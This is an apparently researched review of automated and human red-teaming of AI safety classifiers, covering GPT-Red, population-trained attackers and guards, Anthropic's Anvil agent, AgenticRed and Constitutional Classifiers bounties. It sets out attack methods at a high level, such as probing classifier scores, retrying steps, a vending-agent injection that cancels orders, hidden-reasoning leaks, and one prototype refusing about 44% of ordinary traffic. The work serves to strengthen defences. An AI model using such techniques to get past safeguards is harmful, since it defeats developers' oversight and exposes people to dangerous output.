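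Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection, held at the end of 2025. They removed the human-written attacks, had each AI system write a replacement, and tested the replacements on GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The conditions were not equal, because GPT-Red had trained on this kind of task and the human attacks were already written. The researchers warn that GPT-Red is not universally better than human testers, who may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses.

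The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative because both systems can use the same tools. Each ran three times on ten tasks to steal data from a coding agent, and the two made similar progress on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

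Training clearly made GPT-Red a better attacker than the model it started from. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the population, because the comparison doesn't include an attacker given the same amount of training against a single defender.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the training generalised, Wallace and colleagues ranked one set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case.

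Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded in the competition scenarios, with no other safeguards around the model. None of the human attacks from the competition worked, though one was wrongly graded as a success before inspection. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one difficult class of direct injection, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had substantial robustness training but none against attackers of this kind.

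This is strong evidence that GPT-5.6 became much harder to attack, and reasonable evidence that training against GPT-Red was a main cause. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several generations apart and differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI had also been using forerunners of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. The sub-4% figure comes from an attacker that had trained only on models up to GPT-5.5, so it is a lower bound on what an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might achieve.

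GPT-Red has also had less training on content-policy jailbreaks, which most guards exist to stop, and on multi-turn attacks. Its results therefore support using populations against safety classifiers mainly by analogy. A guard may be easier to train this way because its output is simpler, but it may lack the context that helped GPT-5.6 recognise an injection as something the user never asked for.

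### Four attackers and four guards

Pahwa and colleagues at Amazon Web Services address the question more directly, because they trained guards. Their method, Peer-Relative Policy Optimization, keeps four attackers and four defenders at once. Each is a small set of added weights on top of one shared, frozen language model, so all eight take little more memory than one. They developed the method mainly for reviewing code, then applied it to jailbreaks with few changes.

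In the jailbreak version, each round starts by fixing a condition, which consists of one harmful request and the four current guards, frozen for the moment. Two of the four attackers each rewrite the request as a single prompt. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that the guards protect, answers both prompts, and a separate harm classifier judges the answers. The attacker's reward is

R = F × (1 − q)

F is 1 if the prompt stays on topic and the answer is harmful, and 0 otherwise. The quantity q is the guards' average confidence in blocking the prompt, adjusted for how accurately each guard then judges the answer. During training, the model answers even when the guards would have blocked the prompt. An attack that nearly gets past the guards therefore earns a higher reward than one they catch easily, which lets an attacker learn before any of its attacks fully succeeds.

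In the other half of the round, the attackers are frozen and two guards assess the same prompt. The guards get more reward for confident correct verdicts and lose reward for blocking harmless prompts. The rewards are weighted so that harmless and harmful prompts count equally overall.

### The peer baseline

Reinforcement learning needs to know whether a reward was good or bad, so it usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch. That works poorly when some requests are much harder than others. Pahwa and colleagues subtract the reward of other attackers that faced exactly the same condition. For attacker i among m peers, the result, called the advantage, is

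A_i = R_i − (sum of R_k over the other peers k) ÷ (m − 1)

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely. Suppose two attackers each try a hard request and an easy one:

| | Reward | Minus the batch average (0.5) | Minus the peer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard request, attacker 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Hard request, attacker 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
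| Easy request, attacker 1 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Easy request, attacker 2 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The batch average penalises attacker 2 for the better attack on the hard request and rewards attacker 1 for the worse attack on the easy one. The peer baseline corrects both errors. In league training, the population supplies opponents. Here it also supplies the baseline, which requires no extra resources because the attackers already exist.

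The correction adds some noise of its own, since a peer's reward is itself partly luck. If ρ is the correlation between the rewards of peers that face the same condition, the variance of the advantage relative to the batch-average method is

(1 − ρ) × m ÷ (m − 1)

With two peers, this ratio is below 1 only if ρ exceeds 0.5. In the jailbreak experiment, ρ was about 0.57, which predicts a ratio of 0.86, and the measured ratio was 0.83. The reduction in noise is modest and might not appear in every setting, since the plausible range for ρ went down to 0.48.

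### The tournament and the diversity term

A tournament every 50 rounds keeps the population from converging. In each role it removes the member with the lowest fitness, defined as

fitness = average match result + 0.3 × average distance from the nearest peer

The distance between attackers counts differences in their tactics. For jailbreaks, the researchers sorted tactics into six families before training. Each removed attacker is replaced by either a slightly altered copy of a strong survivor or a blend of two, and the best attackers are never removed. Unusual tactics earn an attacker no extra reward, but they make it more likely to survive. This seems sensible, because a bonus in the reward could favor attackers that are unusual but ineffective.

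At the end, the developers deploy the guard with the highest rating and discard everything else. The population is there to train that one guard.

### The guard experiment

Pahwa and colleagues tested the guards on WildGuardTest, a public benchmark of 1,725 items that already includes adversarial prompts. Each guard served as an input classifier for Qwen3.5-9B. An attack succeeded if it got past the guard and a judge considered the model's answer harmful. They measured over-refusal on 250 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark. WildGuard is a publicly released guard of the same size as theirs.

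| Guard | Attack success | Attack success, another judge | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| WildGuard | 8.9% | 9.6% | 4.2% |
| Supervised training only | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.5% |
| Single co-trained pair | 8.2% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Four separate pairs, guards voting | 6.4% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| Population, batch-average baseline | 5.9% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Full method | 4.6% | 5.3% | 3.8% |

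Supervised training accounts for most of the fall from 36.0%. Training that guard further against a single adapting opponent lowers the rate by one more point, while the full method halves it. Over-refusal rises by only 0.3 points, so the guard did not improve simply by blocking more. The main judge, WildGuard, is also one of the guards compared, but the other judge, Llama Guard 3, ranked the guards in the same order.

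About half of the gain over a single pair does not require training the pairs together. Four pairs that trained separately reached 6.4% when their guards voted, compared with 8.2% for one pair. Voting requires four guards at deployment, while the full method uses one. Training as a population with the ordinary baseline brought the rate to 5.9%, and the peer baseline reduced it to 4.6%. That last reduction is about 22 of the 1,725 items and is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.041 over twelve training runs).

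These percentages understate attack success on harmful requests, because around half of the items are harmless and can't count as successes. On the harmful half, attack success fell from 72.0% with no guard to 9.2% with the full method. On 320 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, which was not used in training, attack success was 41.5% with no guard, 16.8% with supervised training only and 7.2% with the full method.

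The guards barely differ when tested only on labelling prompts as harmful or harmless. The full method's F1 score, which combines precision and the catch rate, was 89.6, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard. A developer who looked only at F1 would miss that attack success fell by half.

These results support the claim that populations train better defenders. They are weak evidence of how well populations find failures, because the researchers used the benchmark's items unchanged and applied no new attacker. The headline result therefore depends on a fixed attack set, which supporters of populations say developers should not rely on.

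### Guards against a trained attacker

An appendix on jailbreak defence partly addresses that objection by testing the trained attackers against several guards. An attempt counted as successful if the prompt passed the guard and a HarmBench classifier judged the model's answer harmful, so the targets were again guarded systems.

| Guard | Success rate of the final attackers |
|---|---|
| Co-trained guard, 25% of the way through training | 38.2% |
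| Co-trained guard, 50% of the way through | 31.5% |
| Guard trained against a frozen attacker | 18.6% |
| Final co-trained guard | 9.3% |

The final guard also held earlier attackers to 5.1% and 6.4%, so it had not forgotten old tactics while it learned new ones.

The difference between 18.6% and 9.3% supports training with an opponent that adapts. However, the comparison somewhat favours the co-trained guard because it had trained against the same line of attackers, while the other guard had encountered only their starting version. A fairer test would use attackers that neither guard had encountered.

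The appendix also shows why scores during training are a poor guide to progress. Attackers and guards improved at about the same rate, so the attackers' success against the current guards averaged 0.11 and showed no clear trend. Their improvement was visible only against the guards from the start of training, where their success rose from 0.14 to 0.41.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The most detailed ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, concern code security. In that version, an attacker makes a working change to a real application and hides a known type of weakness in it, and the defender reviews the change. The system tests whether the change is vulnerable by running the code and attempting an exploit, rather than relying on a model's opinion. The defender's score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable changes it catches and the share of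 safe changes it clears, so guessing scores 50%.

On four applications not used in training, the defender reached 64.8% with the full method and 59.3% with supervised training alone. Freezing the attacker removed most of that improvement, leaving the defender at 60.8%. Removing the tournament's evictions and the diversity term had a smaller effect, leaving it at 63.6%, but also made training less reliable. Five of twelve runs collapsed instead of one, and the attackers used an average of 3.2 of six ways to vary a hidden weakness, down from 5.4.

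In code security, then, an adaptive opponent mattered more than a diverse set of opponents. Pahwa and colleagues describe the population as a precondition for the peer baseline, not an independent source of improvement. Some of the advantage also comes from efficiency. A version in which each attacker made two attempts and served as its own comparison scored 62.4%, because it saw half as many different tasks on the same budget. With twice the budget, it reached 64.4%, not significantly different from the full method.

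The results of these ablations may not carry over to guards. Running an exploit reliably shows whether a code attack worked, while the jailbreak version relies on a classifier and inherits its errors. Even in code security, the defender would need to be used carefully. Pahwa and colleagues calculate that if 1% of changes were vulnerable, only 7.8% of the defender's alerts on the application it trained on would be correct.

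### Do populations find more of a classifier's failures?

In one of two appendix results that bear on this claim, the attackers faced WildGuard, which was not used in their training. Their success rate rose from 12.4% at the start of training to 27.8% at the end, so what they learned was also useful against an unfamiliar guard.

Pahwa and colleagues note that 27.8% is 3.1 times the 8.9% for the benchmark's own items against WildGuard, but this comparison overstates the improvement. The 8.9% is calculated over all items, about half of which are harmless, while all the attackers' prompts start from harmful requests. On the harmful items alone, WildGuard's figure would be about 18%, and the ratio about 1.6. The two sets also contain different requests. The rise from 12.4% to 27.8% is better evidence because both figures come from the same kind of test.

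The population's attackers also used more varied tactics, averaging 5.4 of the six families compared with 3.1 for a single pair. This is the most direct sign that a population resists mode collapse against guards. The population kept tactics that the single pair lost, but it did not discover them. Before co-training, the attackers learned from about 4,000 example rewrites covering all six families, and without this preparation so few of their attacks succeeded that training stalled. The count would also miss any weakness outside the six families, and it would not distinguish between separate weaknesses within one family.

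Other limits of the method affect what its attackers can find. They write single prompts rather than holding conversations. They also don't write harmless prompts, so the guards learn to avoid over-refusal from a fixed bank of 400 examples. By the supporters' own reasoning, guards should soon learn all they can from such a bank, and an adapting opponent might find harmless requests that they wrongly block. Pahwa and colleagues also did not try populations larger than four, so it is unclear whether more attackers would keep finding new failures or mostly repeat one another.

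Neither appendix result compares a population with a lone attacker on the same fixed classifier. The rise to 27.8% could come from training of any kind, and Pahwa and colleagues report no equivalent figure for the attacker from the single pair. Testing the claim would require freezing one classifier, giving both approaches the same number of queries and amount of compute, and counting the distinct weaknesses each finds.

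## The case for one capable searching agent

A frontier language model already contains a good deal of information about attacks on other systems and can revise an attack that fails. Supporters of a single searching agent argue that training a population is therefore unnecessary. The agent's weights stay fixed, and it keeps what it learns about a classifier in its conversation history or a file of past attempts. A developer can use the same agent against a new classifier on the day the classifier is ready.

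Searching this way also avoids two problems with reinforcement learning that *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) identifies. Successes against a strong target are so rare that the attacker has little to learn from, while an attacker trained against a weak target overfits, and its attacks transfer poorly to stronger ones. A searching agent can use a failed attempt because the reply often shows where the attempt failed.

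The advantage is largest on long tasks. Suppose a prohibited task has n steps, and each attempt at a step gets past the classifier with probability p. The average number of attempts needed is

1 ÷ p^n, if the attacker must start again after every failure

n ÷ p, if it can retry each step and keep its progress

With five steps and p at 10%, the first figure is 100,000 and the second is 50. The second figure assumes the operator doesn't cut the attacker off after a few blocked requests.

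### How Anvil works

The main evidence for this view is Anvil, which Anthropic announced in November 2026. According to 智东西, Anthropic built it on an earlier tool called Investigator Agent. Anvil starts many Claude sessions at once. In each one, Claude attacks the target model and its classifiers and adjusts its requests based on the replies. Researchers can supply starting strategies. The attacker also has tools to probe the classifier's score, which can show whether a blocked request came close to passing. In over 84% of sessions, the attacker made at least five attempts in a row to find the boundary of what the classifier allows.

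"One agent" here means one model run in many sessions. The sessions are copies of the same model with no separate training, so they aren't a population the way AlphaStar's exploiters are. They run independently, so a discovery in one doesn't help the others while they run, but findings can carry over to later sessions. For one evaluation, Anthropic prepared a library of 79 sessions, each of which paired a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using the library cut the evaluation from about a day to three hours, and versions of the defence still ranked in the same order.

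Anthropic's previous best automated attacker could rewind a conversation, but it had no tools for probing classifier scores or exploring complex strategies. On similar budgets, it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks against guarded systems, while Anvil completed 118. Anvil's new tools probably explain much of that gap. A stronger underlying model could also explain some of it, because Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a more capable Claude.

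### Anvil against human testers

Anthropic had relied on contractors and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report, but both were producing less as the classifiers improved. In one bounty on a biology classifier, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. A developer may have only hours or days to test a model before release, while attackers have months afterwards.

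The targets in all three of Anthropic's comparisons with people were guarded systems:

| | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 24 pairs of question and classifier | Best submissions from several months of bounties | More severe in 23 pairs, equal in 1, within 24 to 48 hours |
| Cybersecurity, 24 pairs of task and model | Tried 22, reported breaking 11, of which 2 met Anthropic's rule | Broke all 24, each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
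| First substantial leak of hidden reasoning | After about 102,200 requests | After 435 requests |

Anthropic published the biology result in October 2026, in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, without naming Anvil. The bounties ran from 20 April to 11 September, and the system attacked the same eight questions on three generations of production classifiers. To win, it had to match the best human submission for each pair of question and classifier. That was demanding where someone had found a severe jailbreak, but where nobody had found anything, any working jailbreak would presumably count as a win. In the seven-week bounty, nobody had found anything for half the questions. The 23 wins are therefore better evidence that Anvil reliably finds a working jailbreak than that it far outdoes a successful human.

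In a smaller comparison, Anthropic compared the two best universal jailbreak candidates that people had submitted with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case, but five attacks are too few to say much about either group.

In the cybersecurity comparison, the guarded model had to carry out a whole hacking task in a simulated environment without setting off its classifiers. Anthropic required it to complete every step itself, and so rejected nine of the outside experts' 11 successes because they had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. The rule makes sense for measuring the safeguards, since the second model might otherwise do the dangerous part. But real attackers have no reason to follow it, so the count of 11 is arguably closer to the threat that people pose. Anvil's 24 of 24 is well above both 11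 and the stricter count of two.

The most striking ratio, 235 to 1, comes from the comparison on hidden reasoning, the working that a model produces before its answer. But it depends on a single success on each side, and the time to a first success varies a lot by chance. If each side had a constant chance of success per request, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 6 to 9,000. Anvil was very likely more efficient, but the estimate of 235 is too imprecise to carry much weight.

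Comparing the two at the same number of requests is a better measure. By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the people needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and breadth.

The people in this test almost certainly used software to send their requests. They took a little over 27 hours to reach their first leak, averaging about one request per second. They eventually sent about 2.04 million requests, compared with Anvil's 132,000 across 649 sessions. Anvil's result is more impressive because the experts it beat already had some automation.

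### Grading and budgets

Anthropic's researchers scored leaked reasoning by how complete the leak was and set a threshold for calling it substantial. The biology grading is less clear, because Anthropic doesn't explain in the roadmap how it scored severity or who did the scoring. It judged the findings "more substantial in aggregate than our bug bounty findings", which was the test it had set itself. Another developer might have scored the same answers differently. When Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks of Fable's safeguards, it acknowledged that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

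According to Ryan, in the same week as the Anvil announcement, Anthropic advised developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their tests so that others could reproduce them. The roadmap gives no margin of error for the biology result. Its 24 pairs also provide less evidence than 24 separate questions would, because they consist of eight questions tested three times each. An attack that works on one generation of a classifier may well work on the next.

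The budgets were only partly comparable. Anvil's times are elapsed hours with many sessions running at once, while the 430 hours in the biology bounty are the testers' combined working time. Comparing by number of requests is fairer, and in biology Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average for the same number of requests. But request counts leave out the computing used for each request, which is probably much greater for Anvil than for a script.

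In cybersecurity, Anvil may have used more requests than the human testers did. Two outside teams sent over 42,000 requests in a test where they failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Most of the tasks that Anvil completed against guarded systems took 1,000 to 10,000 messages each, so 24 such tasks could take 24,000 to 240,000 messages.

Anthropic produced all of these results itself. It built the attacker and the classifiers, ran the comparisons, and used the biology result to declare a public goal complete before its deadline of 1 January 2027. This is common, and Business Standard reports that much of the field's testing stays inside the companies that build the models. But the results show Anthropic's own safeguards failing, which the company has little reason to exaggerate. So the claim that Anvil breaks these guarded systems is easier to accept than the exact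 margin by which it outperforms people.

### What Anvil had that outsiders lack

Anvil's largest advantage is that its attacker is a Claude model without safeguards. When Anthropic left the attacker's safeguards on, the safeguards blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider who tried to build Anvil on the public version of Claude would therefore make almost no progress. If they had an equally capable Claude without safeguards, they wouldn't need to break the classifier, since that model would answer the prohibited questions directly.

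Someone imitating Anvil would realistically use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's filters. These models are currently weaker attackers, so Anvil's results probably overstate what an imitator could do today. The results are a better guide to what may become possible as open models improve.

Anvil can also probe classifier scores, while an ordinary user typically learns only whether a request went through. Some outsiders get more access. For example, Anthropic gave US and British government testers several early versions of its classifiers before release.

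Scores help, but an attack can succeed without them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, developed an automated attack in which the only feedback it receives is whether the system blocked each input. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. It also got past the input classifier for GPT-5 without starting from human-written attacks. Another outside test, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), found that most successful attacks came from adaptive search, while fixed disguises almost never worked. Both results are independent of Anvil and support the claim that an adaptive automated attacker can find failures without a trained population.

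### Measuring how hard a classifier is to break

Even when an attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, researchers can compare defences by how much effort it needs to beat them. On the cybersecurity tasks, Anvil needed up to 28 times as many messages with the safeguards on. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards. On the hardest benchmark, where the target had to exploit old flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task against the guarded Opus 5. The classifiers didn't prevent these attacks, but they made them take much more effort and gave the operator more chances to notice them.

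Anthropic used the same approach to improve the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. The measure was the number of requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak:

| | Early classifier | Current classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0 times |

Replaying a fixed set of old attacks gave a much more favorable result, with the share that the classifiers missed falling from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil could still break the current classifiers with about three times the effort, but a developer who ran only the replay test might have considered the problem solved.

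The extraction rate for attacks in real traffic also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that other defences changed over the same period, so the drop can't be attributed to Anvil alone. The zero is also consistent with Anvil's continued success, since real attackers may have given up or moved to easier targets before sending thousands of requests.

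### Evolving attack programs without training

AgenticRed, the system that Yuan and colleagues describe, combines a searching model with something closer to a population. It evolves programs that carry out attacks. Each program is a workflow that tells an attacker model how to draft a prompt, use the feedback and decide what to try next. One language model, GPT-5, writes all the programs, and no model's weights change. The search runs as follows:

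1. Start with an archive of a few attack programs that people designed, along with their success rates.
2. GPT-5 reads the archive and writes several new programs.
3. Each new program runs on a small set of harmful requests, and GPT-5 corrects any errors in the code.
4. The most successful program runs on a larger set and joins the archive. The system discards the others and returns to step 2.

Records of failed and successful prompts also pass from one generation to the next, so that later programs don't repeat known failures. Like Anvil, the programs get more feedback than a yes or no. They can read the target's replies and the judge's confidence that an attack worked.

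The search targeted three small language models that had no separate classifiers. Yuan and colleagues measured success on HarmBench with the benchmark's judge and rescored the answers with StrongREJECT, which grades the usefulness of a harmful answer from 0 to 1.

| Target | AgenticRed's success rate | Best earlier method | AgenticRed's StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96% | 60% | 0.58 |
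| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 88% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 83% | 0.85 |

The best program for Llama-2-7B appeared within six generations, and the best for Qwen3-8B within two. The StrongREJECT scores suggest that many of the successes on the Llama models were partial or of low quality, although the scores are still far above the strongest rival's 0.12 and 0.23. Five human annotators also checked 200 answers. The HarmBench judge agreed with their majority verdict 88.5% of the time, but it classed a quarter of the attacks they considered failures as successful.

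The programs also worked on models not used in the search. Without changes, they succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-5.1 and 88% of requests to GPT-5.2. They succeeded on 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 3.5, below the 67.9% reached by an earlier method. None of these tests separates a classifier from the model it protects, so they don't show how well the programs would work against the classifier itself.

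In further experiments, AgenticRed still outperformed the earlier methods with a weaker attacker model. But when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer, the search could no longer match its best results. Without the stronger of its starting programs, the search stopped improving after the second generation. The evolutionary procedure therefore depends on a capable designer and on good human ideas to start from. This partly supports the single-searcher view, because selecting among many programs couldn't make up for a weaker model writing them.

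Claudini, a 2026 project by Panfilov and colleagues, automates a different part of the work. Yuan and colleagues describe it as applying automated research to the algorithms that attacks use.

### One model's blind spots

Running more sessions helps only with weaknesses that the model might think to look for. Suppose a share s of a classifier's weaknesses lies outside anything the model would try, and each session independently misses any other weakness with probability q. The share that m sessions all miss is

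s + (1 − s) × q^m

If s is zero and q is 0.5, twenty sessions miss about one weakness in a million. If s is 0.2, they miss 20%, and a thousand more sessions won't reduce that share.

AgenticRed shows this kind of repetition. In its search against Llama-2-7B, two families of technique appeared in all ten generations and a third in eight. Yuan and colleagues call this mode collapse and attribute it to the designer's training on existing red-teaming papers. In a separate version of the search, they rewarded programs for successful prompts that differed in meaning from earlier ones, and the prompts became steadily more varied. But prompts with different meanings can exploit the same weakness, so the added variety doesn't establish that coverage improved.

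The best evidence for Anvil comes from the biology comparison. Anthropic sampled attack records from people and from Anvil and had Claude sort the strategies into 54 classes. People used 48 of the classes (89%), and Anvil used 36 (67%), including six that people did not use.

Anvil usually got more out of a shared strategy than people did, with a higher average score in 21 of the 30 shared classes. The median score was 0.65 for the classes that only Anvil used and 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. The lower median doesn't necessarily mean that Anvil missed mostly weak strategies, because it also depends on how well people carried them out. Some of the 18 might have been more dangerous if Anvil had used them.

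These counts are rough. A strategy missing from the sample could appear elsewhere in Anvil's records, and some of the 30 shared classes may have come from the starting strategies that researchers can supply. Claude also did the sorting, so it may have drawn finer distinctions among familiar strategies than among unfamiliar ones.

Training a population doesn't automatically avoid this problem. The four attackers that Pahwa and colleagues trained were all small additions to one frozen model, and GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red solved harder tasks after GPT-5.5 stalled, so training can extend what a model does. But nobody has yet shown that a trained population finds kinds of attack its starting model would never try. Attackers built on models from different developers might share fewer blind spots, though those models learn from much of the same published research.

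The searching agent currently has the better record for a developer who wants to know, shortly before release, whether a serious failure exists. Anvil repeatedly broke production systems with their classifiers running, while the population that Pahwa and colleagues trained faced publicly available guards and a small model. The case for the searching agent is much weaker if the developer wants to know what kinds of failure remain. Anthropic could give Anvil the 18 missing classes as starting strategies, and it would probably exploit many of them better than their inventors did, but the ideas would still have come from people.

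## The case for human testers

Supporters of human testing argue that automated attackers miss important failures that people can find. An automated attacker pursues the goal its developers set, using the knowledge already in its model. A biologist may notice a dangerous question that nobody had listed for testing, and an experienced hacker may check whether the classifier is connected properly. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends having subject specialists identify the realistic risks and decide what an appropriate answer looks like.

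*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 defences for language models, some of them classifiers, failed against attackers who adapted to them, including people. Most of these defences had looked nearly unbreakable on fixed attack sets. On a selected subset, people collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. This result compares a crowd with a single search program, and automated attackers have improved a good deal since.

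### The 2025 prototype

Much of the evidence about human testers comes from Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that used an input classifier and an output classifier to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. Of those invited, 183 actively took part over two months.

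The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak. The researchers focused on this kind because a non-expert would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In the bounty, one strategy had to get answers to ten prohibited questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as a typical one from a model without safeguards. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the strategy got the model to answer.

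The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. The researchers measured activity in the usage logs and calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours. This gave a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high if participants overstated their hours.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six to that standard across all their reports.

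Sharma and colleagues use that result in a rough model of a weapons project, where an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the project had ten steps and needed a detailed answer at every one, the chance of getting them all would be

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which the bounty's results contradict. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. An attacker whose project depended on easy questions would have a much higher chance of success than 0.6%.

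The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have deployed it. A classifier that blocks that much is hard to get past, so its success is only weak evidence that a version people would tolerate using would also resist attacks.

The researchers found that people mostly earned the best scores by exploiting the way the judge awarded marks, much as trained attackers do, and that many of the resulting answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted. Participants also had little reason to improve an answer past the halfway mark, because it already qualified for payment.

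One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. An attacker trained against a copy of the classifier would never encounter this fault, because it exists only in the complete system. An automated attacker run against the complete system might well find it, so the example mostly supports testing the system that users will face.

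### The automated test and the public challenge

Anthropic next trained a version that was practical to run, using smaller classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. It tested this version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic, 86% of them worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% worked on the guarded system. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was within sampling error, and increased the computation required by 23.7%. No single way of disguising the requests got the system to answer all ten test questions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

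In a public challenge in February 2025, a participant found a universal jailbreak for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. For a week, anyone could try to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least the first question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. The other two used methods that did not count as universal under the contest's rules.

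The system's five days of resistance are less impressive than they sound, because they may mainly reflect how long the work took. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Someone who started on the first day and worked seven hours a day would have reached 33 hours only on the fifth.

The challenge took about as many hours as the prototype's bounty, but only the challenge produced a universal jailbreak. The difference may come from the classifiers or from the rules. Bounty participants could usually resubmit a report once after feedback, while challenge participants could consult an automated grader repeatedly. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. A real attacker would have no such grader and would have to follow the model's instructions to learn whether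 they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

The 4.4% figure was only an average over fixed prompts, so the episode is strong evidence against relying on a fixed automated test. It is weaker evidence against automated attackers that adapt, because the 10,000 prompts stayed the same whatever the classifiers did. Human and machine effort were also hard to separate in these campaigns, because some participants in the earlier bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks.

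### What the 2026 successor changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems that people attacked under similar bounties. They count a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Guarded system | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
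|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first change, the exchange classifier, needed 50% more compute, so the researchers next put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to the exchange classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

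The production system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the protected model's own internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score for those exchanges combines the probe's score with that of an external classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

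The mistakes of the probe and the external classifier are less correlated than those of two external classifiers, so an attacker has to find something that gets past two rather different detectors at once.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. They found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. They had found four such attacks on the oldest system, in 27 hours on average, and one on the exchange classifier, in 100 hours.

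The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 queries would be expected to turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. The chance of finding one or none would then be

(1 + 3.7) × e^(−3.7) ≈ 12%

The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed half of the questions and raised the top reward between the second and third campaigns. The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in robustness.

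Tests of the two-stage system show how much the results depend on who takes part. Across the bounty's 569,000 queries, no single attack got the system to answer every question in as much detail as a model without safeguards would have. Experts working outside the bounty then used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks in the same system that the bounty had missed. Similarly, the discovery of only one vulnerability in the production system could reflect the limits of the people testing it.

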